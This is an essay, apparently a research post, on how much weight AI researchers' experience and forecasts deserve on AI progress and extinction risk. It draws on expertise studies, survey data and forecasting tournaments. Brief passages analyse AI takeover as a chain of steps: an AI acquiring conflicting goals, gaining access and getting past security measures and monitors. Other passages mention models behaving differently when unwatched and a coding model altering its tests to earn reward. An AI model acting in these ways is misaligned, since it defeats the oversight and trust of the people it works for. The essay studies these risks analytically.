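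Excluding most of a field can be reasonable if the people who remain are much better judges. But a ten-year rule applied in 2026 keeps only people who entered AI before the transformer existed, many of whom trained on methods that few people now use. The field's rapid growth is also a problem for anyone who relies on the views of a majority of AI researchers, because most people in a fast-growing field are fairly new to it.

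### Where the ten-year rule comes from

Akgun and Hosseini justified their threshold by citing the widely accepted idea that "10 years or 10,000 hours of deliberate practice" indicates expertise. The ten-year figure comes from research on chess. In 1973 Herbert Simon and William Chase observed that almost nobody had become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense preparation.

The 10,000-hour figure comes from the psychologist Anders Ericsson, who with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer studied violinists at a music academy in West Berlin. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993) compared ten students whom the teachers considered potential soloists, ten good students and ten training as music teachers. All thirty estimated how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the potential soloists had averaged 7,410 hours, the good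 students 5,301 and the future teachers 3,420. By 20, the potential soloists' average had passed 10,000 hours.

That figure was an average for students who were still improving, and Ericsson later objected when popular writers turned it into a threshold. He counted only deliberate practice, which consists of exercises designed to improve a particular weakness, with feedback and repeated attempts. He explicitly distinguished this from doing one's job, so for most employees ten years of work does not amount to 10,000 hours of deliberate practice. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would reach 10,000 in five years if all work counted, but would need fifty years if only four hours a week met Ericsson's definition.

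Even deliberate practice may explain less of the difference in performance in a profession than in music. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies and found that it accounted for 26% of the differences in performance in games and 21% in music, but less than 1% in professions. Professional performance is hard to measure, which could hide part of the effect. Still, the evidence behind the ten-year rule comes mostly from chess and music, and AI research is more like the professions.

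### Doctors, surgeons and other experts

Medicine offers better evidence on whether experienced professionals do their jobs better, because many studies record both how long doctors have practised and how well they treat patients. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai's *Systematic Review* (2005) covered 59 articles, published from 1966 to mid-2004, that related years in practice, or age, to knowledge or quality of care. In 32 of the 62 evaluations in these articles (52%), doctors with more experience did worse on every outcome measured, and in another 13 they did worse on some outcomes. Only two found that more experienced doctors did better on any outcome without doing worse on others. Two more found that performance rose with experience at first and then fell.

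All 12 studies of medical knowledge found that more experienced doctors knew less. In one, 1,211 doctors gave their opinions of heart attack treatments. Those under 40 were more likely to believe in drugs that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in one that trials had discredited. The older doctors had presumably learned what was standard when they trained. Collins's explanation of why detectors go underground had gone out of date in the same way.

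The evidence on patients' survival was weaker. In the strongest study, of 39,007 heart-attack patients, mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated. The standard error was 0.27%, which puts the result just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. None of these comparisons separates the effect of ageing from the effect of when a doctor trained. A doctor who graduated in 1965 may know less about HIV than one who graduated in 1990, even if the older doctor's skills haven't declined.

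*Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) followed up the review by Choudhry and colleagues, which some people cite as proof that experience makes doctors worse. It covered studies published from June 2004 to November 2020 and found almost the opposite balance. Of 63 evaluations, 43% found that care improved with experience on at least some measures, 35% found no association and 22% found that care got worse. The clearest benefit was in safety, particularly in surgery.

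In *Physician Age and Patient Outcomes*, Heybati, Jacox and colleagues (2026) reviewed 17 studies covering 7.3 million patients. Patients of older surgeons generally had lower mortality. The three studies of medical rather than surgical care provided some evidence that patients of younger doctors did better. None of the studies was a randomised trial, seven had a severe or critical risk of bias, and the cutoff for "older" ranged from 45 to 65. Hospitals may also give experienced surgeons different patients. Taken together, the reviews suggest that the value of experience depends on the task, and they don't support any general rule about it.

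Reputation, which often grows with tenure, is a worse predictor of performance. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of test questions. The experts largely agreed with each other, but their rankings poorly predicted who actually did well. People may agree about who is good because they are all judging by the same titles and age.

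*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a study of judgements about the Great Barrier Reef, tested 76 people and found no clear difference in performance by age, title, employer or previous work as an expert adviser on the reef. The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the other 22, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. This modestly supports using publications as a measure of expertise, but the result needs repeating because it was one of several comparisons.

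Studies like these can miss a real benefit of experience if they compare only people who are already good. In *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory*, fingerprint examiners easily beat novices at remembering prints. Among the 30 examiners, the correlation between years of experience and accuracy was 0.32, which was not statistically significant, but with so few people the true figure could be anything from about zero to 0.6. Training clearly mattered, but the study was too small to show whether examiners who already had many years of experience kept improving with more.

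### When experienced intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered an explanation for why experience helps in some jobs and not in others. Klein had studied firefighters and nurses who made good decisions quickly without being able to explain them. Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were often less accurate than a simple formula. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where they disagreed but came to agree on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition.

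For experience to produce expertise, the environment has to be regular enough for the available cues to help predict what will happen. People also need to be able to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care can sometimes recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it, because sick babies show similar signs and the nurses soon find out whether they were right. People who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts have too little regularity to learn from, however long they do it. A regular environment can still involve luck, as in poker, where the odds are stable and a player sees thousands of hands.

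These conditions fit the medical evidence fairly well. A surgeon often learns within hours or days that an operation has gone wrong, but a doctor who fails to prescribe aspirin may never find out which patient it would have saved.

In AI, tuning a training run meets both conditions better than most tasks. A researcher chooses settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. If the rate is too high, the model's error may jump within minutes. Someone who runs five small experiments a day, 200 days a year, sees 1,000 results in that time, and similar mistakes produce similar error curves. If that person says a run looks wrong, colleagues should listen even if the person can't explain why. The largest runs are harder to learn from because they take months and few people have overseen many of them. The feedback also covers only what researchers measure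 during training, which may not include how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

Experience helps less in predicting next year's models. Some trends are regular, such as the fall in error as companies train larger models on more data, but it is harder to predict which abilities will appear or how much investors will pay for them. Feedback is also slow. Twenty years in the field allow at most twenty rounds of one-year predictions, and a researcher who never wrote them down can easily misremember them as correct. A written record of past forecasts is therefore much better evidence of expertise than years of experience.

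Judging whether AI will cause human extinction meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. No one has observed a case, and no one would survive to learn from one. A researcher therefore cannot develop a reliable intuition about this from thirty years of building AI systems, whether they feel the danger is absurd or imminent. Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not others, and often don't notice where their skill ends. An engineer with excellent intuition about training runs may feel just as sure about extinction, where they lack that skill.

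The two conditions apply to intuition, but researchers can also give arguments for or against catastrophe. Others can examine the steps of an argument, and experience may help with some of them. For example, researchers can test hundreds of times whether a model behaves differently when given signs that nobody is watching. The relevant experience is with recent models, so someone who has run such tests for two years may know more than someone with thirty years in AI.

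### What veterans know

The best argument for valuing long experience in AI is that veterans remember events that newcomers would have to look up, and might not think to. Someone who joined the field after ChatGPT has seen only rapid progress. Someone who worked in it in the 1980s saw companies sell expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, and then saw the market collapse when the programs proved brittle and costly to maintain. That experience is a good reason to ask whether an impressive demonstration will work outside the laboratory.

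Old methods also come back into use. Neural networks returned after years of neglect, and developers now train language models with reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards that researchers have been developing since the 1980s. People who knew these methods earlier can warn others about their faults. Researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability are now rediscovering the faults of older methods.

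Grace and colleagues' survey illustrates how short most researchers' experience of the field is. Respondents were asked whether progress in their area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it, and 60% said the second half, while 17% said the first. Someone with the median tenure of five years was comparing one period of two and a half years with another, and only a veteran could compare the present with a real slump.

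The case against relying on veterans starts with the same history. A researcher who spent the 1990s writing rules by hand learned a great deal that does not apply to neural networks. Some of it may even be misleading, such as a sense of which problems are hard. A researcher who correctly dismissed three waves of excitement after seeing promises fail may also dismiss the fourth out of habit.

Veterans also have reputations to protect. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin looked for signs of this in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). After an eminent scientist died unexpectedly early, people who had never worked with that scientist published more in the field, drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. This doesn't show that the eminent scientists deliberately blocked anyone, since outsiders may have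 been reluctant to compete with them. AI may differ from biology, but a professor known for decades of arguing that neural networks cannot reason and a writer known for warning that AI will kill everyone would both damage their reputations by admitting a mistake.

Long experience is most useful when veterans supply facts that others can check, such as what people tried in 1988 and why it failed, but it is much less useful as a reason to accept their conclusions.

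### Tenure and views on AI risk

If experience taught people the truth about AI risk, veterans and newcomers should hold different views. AI Impacts has the best data on this. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, and grouped the answers by the year respondents started a doctorate and by their time in their current field. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The figure for all respondents was 57.8%.

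| Minimum tenure in 2023 | Counted from the start of a doctorate | Counted as time in current field |
|---|---|---|
| About 5 years | 58.8% | 54.4% |
| About 10 years | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| About 20 years | 54.7% | 48.0% |

Years since the doctorate make almost no difference to concern until the twenty-year group, and little even then. Concern falls steadily with years in the current field. The table understates the contrast with newcomers because everyone in the twenty-year group is also in the five-year group. If half of the respondents had at least five years in their field, as the median suggests, about 61% of the other half must have given at least a 5% chance, 13 percentage points more than among those with twenty years.

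The gap could mean that long experience makes people rightly sceptical or makes them complacent. It could also come from the way the question counts years. A researcher who worked on computer vision for fifteen years, became worried about AI and moved to alignment in 2020 has only three years in the current field. Moves like this by worried researchers would lower apparent concern among veterans and raise it among newcomers, even if experience changed nobody's opinion. Some of the gap may also be chance, because few researchers have spent twenty years in one field. If the twenty-year group had 60 members, its figure would have a margin of error of about 13 points.

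Respondents' years of experience made no significant difference to when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. The comparison included only 208 people in four groups, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

In the survey, nearly half of the researchers with twenty years in their field gave the danger at least a 5% chance. The results offer little support for the claim that experienced researchers know the danger is imaginary, or for the claim that people worry more the longer they work on AI.

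Time spent thinking about the risk itself might matter more than time in the field, but the data on this are unreliable. Grace and colleagues report that 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought about it little. Together, that is about 1,000 people. But only 38% of all 2,704 people who answered the question, or about 1,030, gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. That would leave about 30 of the roughly 970 respondents who had thought about the subject a moderate amount, or 3%. This is far below the 34% among those who had thought about it little, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

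The separate question on extinction does not have this problem, and people who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates there too. But as Grace and colleagues point out about their comparison, people may think about the risk because they are already worried, so the difference does not show that thinking about it made them more worried or more accurate.

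## How well AI researchers have predicted AI

If working on AI teaches people how the technology will develop, AI researchers should forecast it better than outsiders. Psychologists have been testing similar claims about other professions since the 1980s. Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to test the claim about AI researchers, at least for predictions a few years ahead.

### Political experts and early AI predictions

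The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They gave probabilities for events such as a change of government or a rise in a country's debt. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock scored about 82,000 forecasts. The experts beat a group of undergraduates, but in their own fields they did hardly any better than experts from other fields. Simple rules that extended recent trends beat almost everyone. People who drew on many ideas and doubted their own conclusions did better than people who explained everything with one theory.

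This result need not hold for AI, where some measures of progress rise fairly steadily.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts gave a similar spread of dates, and predictions that had already failed resembled those whose dates had not yet passed. If people keep predicting human-level AI in about twenty years, whatever year it is, they probably aren't basing the date on much evidence.

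Armstrong and Sotala could not measure who was more accurate, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Two groups can also agree because both are right. The sample came from people who had chosen to publish a prediction, and bold predictions are easier to publish. Armstrong and Sotala also had to decide who was an expert and reduce sometimes vague statements to a single year. Their study is a good reason to doubt that expertise helped people predict when human-level AI would arrive, but it provides little evidence about shorter-term forecasts.

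### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock later found that some generalists forecast consistently well, and called those with the best records in forecasting tournaments superforecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, brought 80 of them together with 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers looked for experts through universities, companies and groups that work on existential risk, advertised on blogs and Twitter, and picked the applicants whose backgrounds showed the most expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts were not representative of their fields.

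Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a forecasting tournament for superforecasters and experts. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. They could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations. By the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. The organisers had hoped that the two groups would converge on good predictions, but in most categories of risk they didn't.

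Nobody can score those estimates yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
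| Score reached on QuALITY, reading comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised, but on every question they still gave the actual outcome less than a 50% chance. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one success for the experts than to four.

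Some of the experts' lead may have come from optimism about their own subject, since expecting quick progress makes forecasts more accurate when a field happens to be progressing quickly. On climate technology, the experts again expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but this time they were less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, against $4.50 from superforecasters, and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' figure, but the actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes.

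Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group did better than the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. Tetlock found something similar in politics. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than belonging to either group did. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's answer.

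### Milestones in the AI Impacts survey

The tournament included few AI researchers. For AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked thousands of them when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. A task counted as "feasible" once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. About 250 people answered for each task.

Several of the short labels in the survey's charts leave out a condition, so anyone judging whether these forecasts were right has to check the wording first. The dates below are those by which respondents collectively gave at least even odds.

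| Task, with its main conditions | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From a one-sentence description, download and fine-tune an open-source language model so that it scores better on a set benchmark | By 2028 | Almost certainly feasible |
| Do as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | By 2033 | Done |
| Write a novel or short story good enough to make the New York Times best-seller list | By 2033 | Hard to judge |
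| Physically wire a new house | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, and come up with the theorems too | 2045 | Partly done |
| Solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, without more human input | 2050 | Apparently done, if the human help was small |

The best evidence on fine-tuning is RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning tasks. According to Epoch AI, AI scored 1.13 on it by the end of 2025, where 1 is the level set by human experts. RE-Bench gives the system some starting code, but the task as worded in the survey does not. On the 2024 Putnam, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

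The forecasts badly underestimated AI's progress in research mathematics. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven famous problems in 2000. Respondents had given even odds of a result like this by 2050. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

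A published solution doesn't show how much people steered the system, so it's debatable whether the condition about human input was met. But the survey asked only whether a leading lab could do it within a year, and with hundreds of problems solved, it would be odd to answer no. The milestone on publishable theorems is harder to judge, because the system has to choose what to prove as well as prove it, and most of the celebrated results answer questions that people had already asked.

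Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write a best-selling story within ten years, prove theorems in 22 and solve a famous unsolved problem in 27, so they expected the story to come at least 12 years before the theorems and 17 before the unsolved problem. It is hard to tell whether AI can already write a best-seller, because sales also depend on publicity and the author's name. Either way, the 17-year gap was wrong, because AI was solving important open problems within about three years of the survey, and a story written after the survey could have preceded them by only about that long.

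A computer can check a proof, so an AI system learning mathematics can get clear feedback on every attempt, while nobody has a comparable test for a good novel. Researchers probably expected mathematics to be harder for AI because very few people can do research mathematics and many can tell a story.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024, when researchers had seen another year of progress. According to Todd, the median answer from more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, which was 28 years too late.

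### How much can one miss show?

When well-calibrated forecasters give even odds that milestones will be reached by certain dates, about half should arrive early, and a few very early. The maths results count against the respondents mainly because the error was so large and fits with the other underestimates.

The headline dates also depend on how AI Impacts asked the questions and combined the answers. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability for certain years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date was 2116. Adamczewski (2024),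 in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merged the answers about tasks and occupations, used medians instead of means, and got 2073.

The mathematics forecast was too late even allowing for these choices. If the way of asking had mattered as much there as it did for machines that outperform people at everything, the more optimistic half of the respondents would still have given a date of around 2042, which is 16 years late.

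The forecasts also changed a lot after ChatGPT came out. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for machines that outperform people at every task moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved 13 years earlier. Researchers who understood where the field was going should have revised their forecasts less in response to a product built with methods they already knew. Highly cited respondents did not give significantly different dates from those with few citations, so there is no sign that a smaller, more distinguished group predicted better.

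### Forecasts made since 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey that asked 421 people at the start of 2025 to forecast AI developments that year. Most had found the survey through the newsletter and X account of the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience with AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

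These junior respondents predicted benchmark results well. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the top AI score was 2% when the survey opened. Their median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast was slightly too high for a test of software repairs (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and much too low for a test of hacking skills (62%, against 82%). They were worse at predicting revenue and public opinion. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice the forecast of $16 billion. The share of Americans who called technology the country's most important problem was 0.6%, less than a third of the forecast.

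The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, LEAP, of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a 10% chance that it would do so by 2027, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts, so the experts had no visible advantage in predicting the most striking result of 2026.

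Experts disagreed among themselves far more than the groups differed from each other, so you can't infer much about someone's forecasts from knowing that they are an AI expert. A quarter of the experts thought there was at least an even chance of such a result by 2030. Superforecasters were similarly divided over LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% on the hard problems by 2030.

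In October 2026, Todd, a writer on AI and LEAP panellist, compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Someone who took what company leaders expected within six months and allowed six to 18 months for it to happen would have forecast well.

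Todd also graded his own forecasts poorly. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected, but they reached 94% by September. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro was also well above average, but models had scored 53% a year before the deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

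His ranking is plausible and agrees with the tournament's AI results, but he did not calculate an overall score for each group, and many of the forecasts are correlated. If AI progress speeds up, everyone who expected a slowdown is wrong on all of those questions. Company leaders also know more than anyone else about their unreleased models and have some control over when to release them.

The order of the groups isn't fixed either. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts, apparently because they had learned from forecasts that were too slow. The survey asked about a measure from the evaluation group METR, which times human experts on software tasks and finds the longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Superforecasters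 expected that length to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, experts 3.4 and the public 3. It reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Asked when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030.

### When experts were too fast

AI researchers have also erred in the other direction, especially about jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his recent explanation of why that did not happen. He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He also said he "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do", because he had based his idea of the profession on one former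 student who disliked company and spent his days interpreting images.

Hinton was a good judge of what neural networks would learn to recognize in images, but he was wrong about hospitals, where he was not an expert. The commentator Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, makes the same distinction more generally. He accepts that people in the industry were right that AI would improve very fast, but asks why growth and employment have changed so little if they were also right that it would transform the world. Todd agrees that the large economic effects have not arrived, but points out that he and most other forecasters did not expect them by now.

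### From benchmarks to extinction

AI experts and superforecasters gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of eight. The experts' forecasts of AI benchmark results turned out to be more accurate, but that implies their estimate of extinction risk is also better only if the two kinds of forecast draw on the same skill.

Forecasts of AI benchmarks bear on estimates of AI risk because anyone estimating the danger from very capable AI needs a view of how soon it will exist, and the benchmarks tested that view. The superforecasters may also have given low probabilities to both an olympiad gold medal (2.3%) and extinction (0.38%) because they assumed that the world would go on roughly as before. That assumption usually works well, but it is least reliable when something really new happens, and the 2.3% already looks too low.

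The argument on the other side starts with what the benchmarks left out. A simplified estimate of the risk has two parts:

chance of extinction by 2100 = chance that AI capable of causing it arrives × chance of extinction if it arrives.

Benchmark forecasts mostly test the first part, whether such AI will arrive. Suppose a superforecaster had put that chance at 50%. An overall risk of 0.38% would then imply a 0.76% chance of extinction if such AI arrives. Becoming certain that it would arrive would therefore raise the overall estimate only to 0.76%, about a quarter of the AI experts' 3%. Raising the estimated chance of arrival could close the whole gap only if the superforecaster had started below 13%. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters and experts both gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. These were not the same groups as in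 2022, but the real disagreement seems to be about what happens after such AI arrives.

The two parts are related, since AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to make it safe. A superforecaster who underestimated how fast capabilities would improve should probably raise their estimate for the second part too. How much to raise it depends on how hard such systems are to control and on what companies and governments do, and an AI's score on a mathematics test is poor evidence about either.

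Tournament participants who were more accurate on the 38 resolved questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. This evidence is limited because most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and a few dozen questions measure a person's skill only roughly. But Epoch AI's review similarly found that people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Accuracy over that year therefore did not identify who expected fast progress, let alone who was right about its consequences.

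In March 2022, three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

The benchmark results should therefore change people's views on timing more than their views on danger. They are a good reason to give less weight to anyone who dismisses AI risk because they think powerful AI is many decades away, including the superforecasters and AI researchers who said so. They are a much weaker reason to adopt the AI experts' 3% estimate, or the higher figures common among people who work on AI safety. The results don't count against a critic who expected rapid progress and still thinks the systems will be controllable.

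The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but the argument about extinction will still depend on the second part of the estimate.

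## Which kinds of knowledge bear on AI risk

Superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what would happen once very capable AI arrived. Answering that question takes knowledge of engineering, biology, business and government, and few people know much about more than one or two of these fields. Splitting AI risk into claims that somebody could be an expert on makes it easier to say who the experts are.

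### Helping someone cause a pandemic

The claim that AI will help someone cause a pandemic is true only if a model gives that person help they could not easily get elsewhere. The person would also have to make a serious attempt, the laboratory work would have to succeed, and the disease would have to spread despite efforts to stop it.

Machine-learning researchers know the most about the model. They can measure how well it answers questions about viruses and how easily a user can get around its refusals. They still need virologists to judge whether an answer would work in a laboratory, because a computer scientist can't tell a correct set of instructions from a fluent one with one wrong step.

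Virologists also know which steps beginners usually fail at. Much laboratory skill, such as noticing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy, comes from practice, and written advice may not replace that practice. In a good test, beginners would try to grow a harmless virus, half of them with a model's help and half without. Biologists would have to run the test, and the machine-learning researchers would mainly supply the model.

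Terrorism scholars and intelligence analysts know more than biologists or machine-learning researchers about who would attempt a biological attack. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because the sect had used a strain meant for animal vaccines. Aum had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill, so technical mistakes alone can defeat an attack. Judging whether a current AI model would have caught the mistake requires both biologists and machine-learning researchers, but estimating how many groups would get as far as Aum did is outside both fields.

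If an attack started an outbreak, its size would depend on how quickly doctors noticed it and how fast companies could make a vaccine. Epidemiologists and public-health officials understand both factors best.

Two invented estimates show how much these other fields matter. Each percentage assumes that everything above it in the table has already happened.

| Part of the claim | First person | Second person |
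|---|---|---|
| A model gives useful help and its safeguards fail | 90% | 90% |
| Someone uses the help in a serious attempt | 20% | 50% |
| The laboratory work succeeds | 5% | 30% |
| The disease spreads widely despite public-health measures | 30% | 60% |
| All of the above | 0.27% | 8.1% |

They agree completely about the model, yet their overall estimates differ by a factor of 30. If further tests convinced the first person that the model was certain to help, that person's estimate would rise only from 0.27% to 0.30%.

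Machine-learning research matters far more while people still doubt that models can help beginners with virology at all. If models can't help, the claim that they add to the risk is false, whatever virologists think about the later steps. This research also matters when models change quickly. A virologist who last tried a chatbot two years ago may be right about where beginners fail but wrong about whether a model can now get them past that point.

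### Taking control from humans

Machine-learning research covers more of the claim that advanced AI will take control from humans, but not all of it.

| What would have to happen | Who knows about it | Place of machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to overcome human opposition | Machine-learning researchers, chip engineers, economists who study investment | Central, though money and hardware also set the pace |
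| Training gives it goals that conflict with people's | Machine-learning researchers, with philosophers on what counts as a goal | Central |
| People give it enough access to act on those goals | Managers, sociologists of organisations, military specialists | One input among several |
| It gets past security measures | Computer-security specialists, machine-learning researchers who build monitors | One input among several |
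| Governments and other institutions fail to respond in time | Political scientists, historians, lawyers | Minor |

Outsiders need machine-learning researchers most for the part about goals. Developers adjust a language model's weights so that its outputs score better, rather than writing a goal into it, and several different tendencies can produce the same score. A coding model that earns a reward whenever a program passes its tests might learn to repair programs or to alter the tests. Machine-learning researchers can run experiments to find out which it learned, but a political scientist's expertise doesn't help answer that question.

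The engineer who trained a model may know no more than their colleagues about how much access it will get. Access matters because a model with bad goals can do much less harm if it only answers questions than if it also runs a company's servers. How much access it gets depends on what customers want, what rivals are offering and whether a manager is willing to delay a product.

Experts who appear to disagree about AI risk may be talking about different parts of it. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (The Conversation, 2025), five academics answered the title question. Niusha Shafiabady, who works on computational intelligence, said yes, citing how quickly leading models were gaining general abilities. Aaron Snoswell thought that if existential risks were anywhere, they were in people's decisions rather than in the code. Both could be right, because a disaster may require both a capable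 model and a reckless decision.

Sceptics use breakdowns of this kind too. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible, and examines what would have to happen for a rogue AI to cause extinction. It treats extinction by a rogue superintelligence as unlikely but not impossible, and mass death from the misuse of less advanced AI as a real possibility.

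Almost any claim can look improbable if it is broken into enough steps. Five steps at 50% each give 3%, while five at 90% give 59%. People often set the later figures too low because they forget that each one assumes the earlier steps have happened. If an AI has already defeated a company's security, for example, the institutions around that company are probably weaker than average. A list of steps also describes only one route to the outcome. People might lose control gradually by handing decisions over, without any AI having to break through defences. Breakdowns are therefore more useful for finding out whom to ask than for calculating a final probability. A single overall estimate, however, lets people skip the steps they know nothing about.

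### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne described what goes wrong when people who are competent in one field pass judgement in another where they aren't. He called them epistemic trespassers. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel prizes for chemistry and for peace and later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't have the effects he promised.

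Ballantyne counts someone as an expert in a field if they have enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser may lack the evidence, the skill or both. Fields in his sense can be very narrow, so calling someone an expert on a whole discipline usually describes their social position rather than their competence. He objects to people holding confident opinions about a subject they don't know, but not to their looking into it.

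Pauling's case is easy to spot, but Ballantyne thinks most trespassing is subtler and comes from what he calls hybridized questions, which need evidence or skills from more than one field. One example is what killed the dinosaurs, because palaeontologists, geologists and climate scientists each have part of the evidence. Both AI claims above raise hybridized questions, so almost everyone with a firm opinion about them is trespassing in some field.

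He considers three excuses that trespassers could offer, and people on both sides of the argument about AI use versions of all three.

Experts in one field can wrongly assume that another field has nothing relevant to contribute. A philosopher might make this mistake by arguing that the details of neural networks don't matter because any sufficiently intelligent agent would resist being switched off. Whether a trained network behaves like the agent in that argument is a question about neural networks. A computer scientist can make the same mistake about politics by assuming it is obvious whether governments will ban a dangerous system, without asking anyone who studies how governments have handled dangerous technologies.

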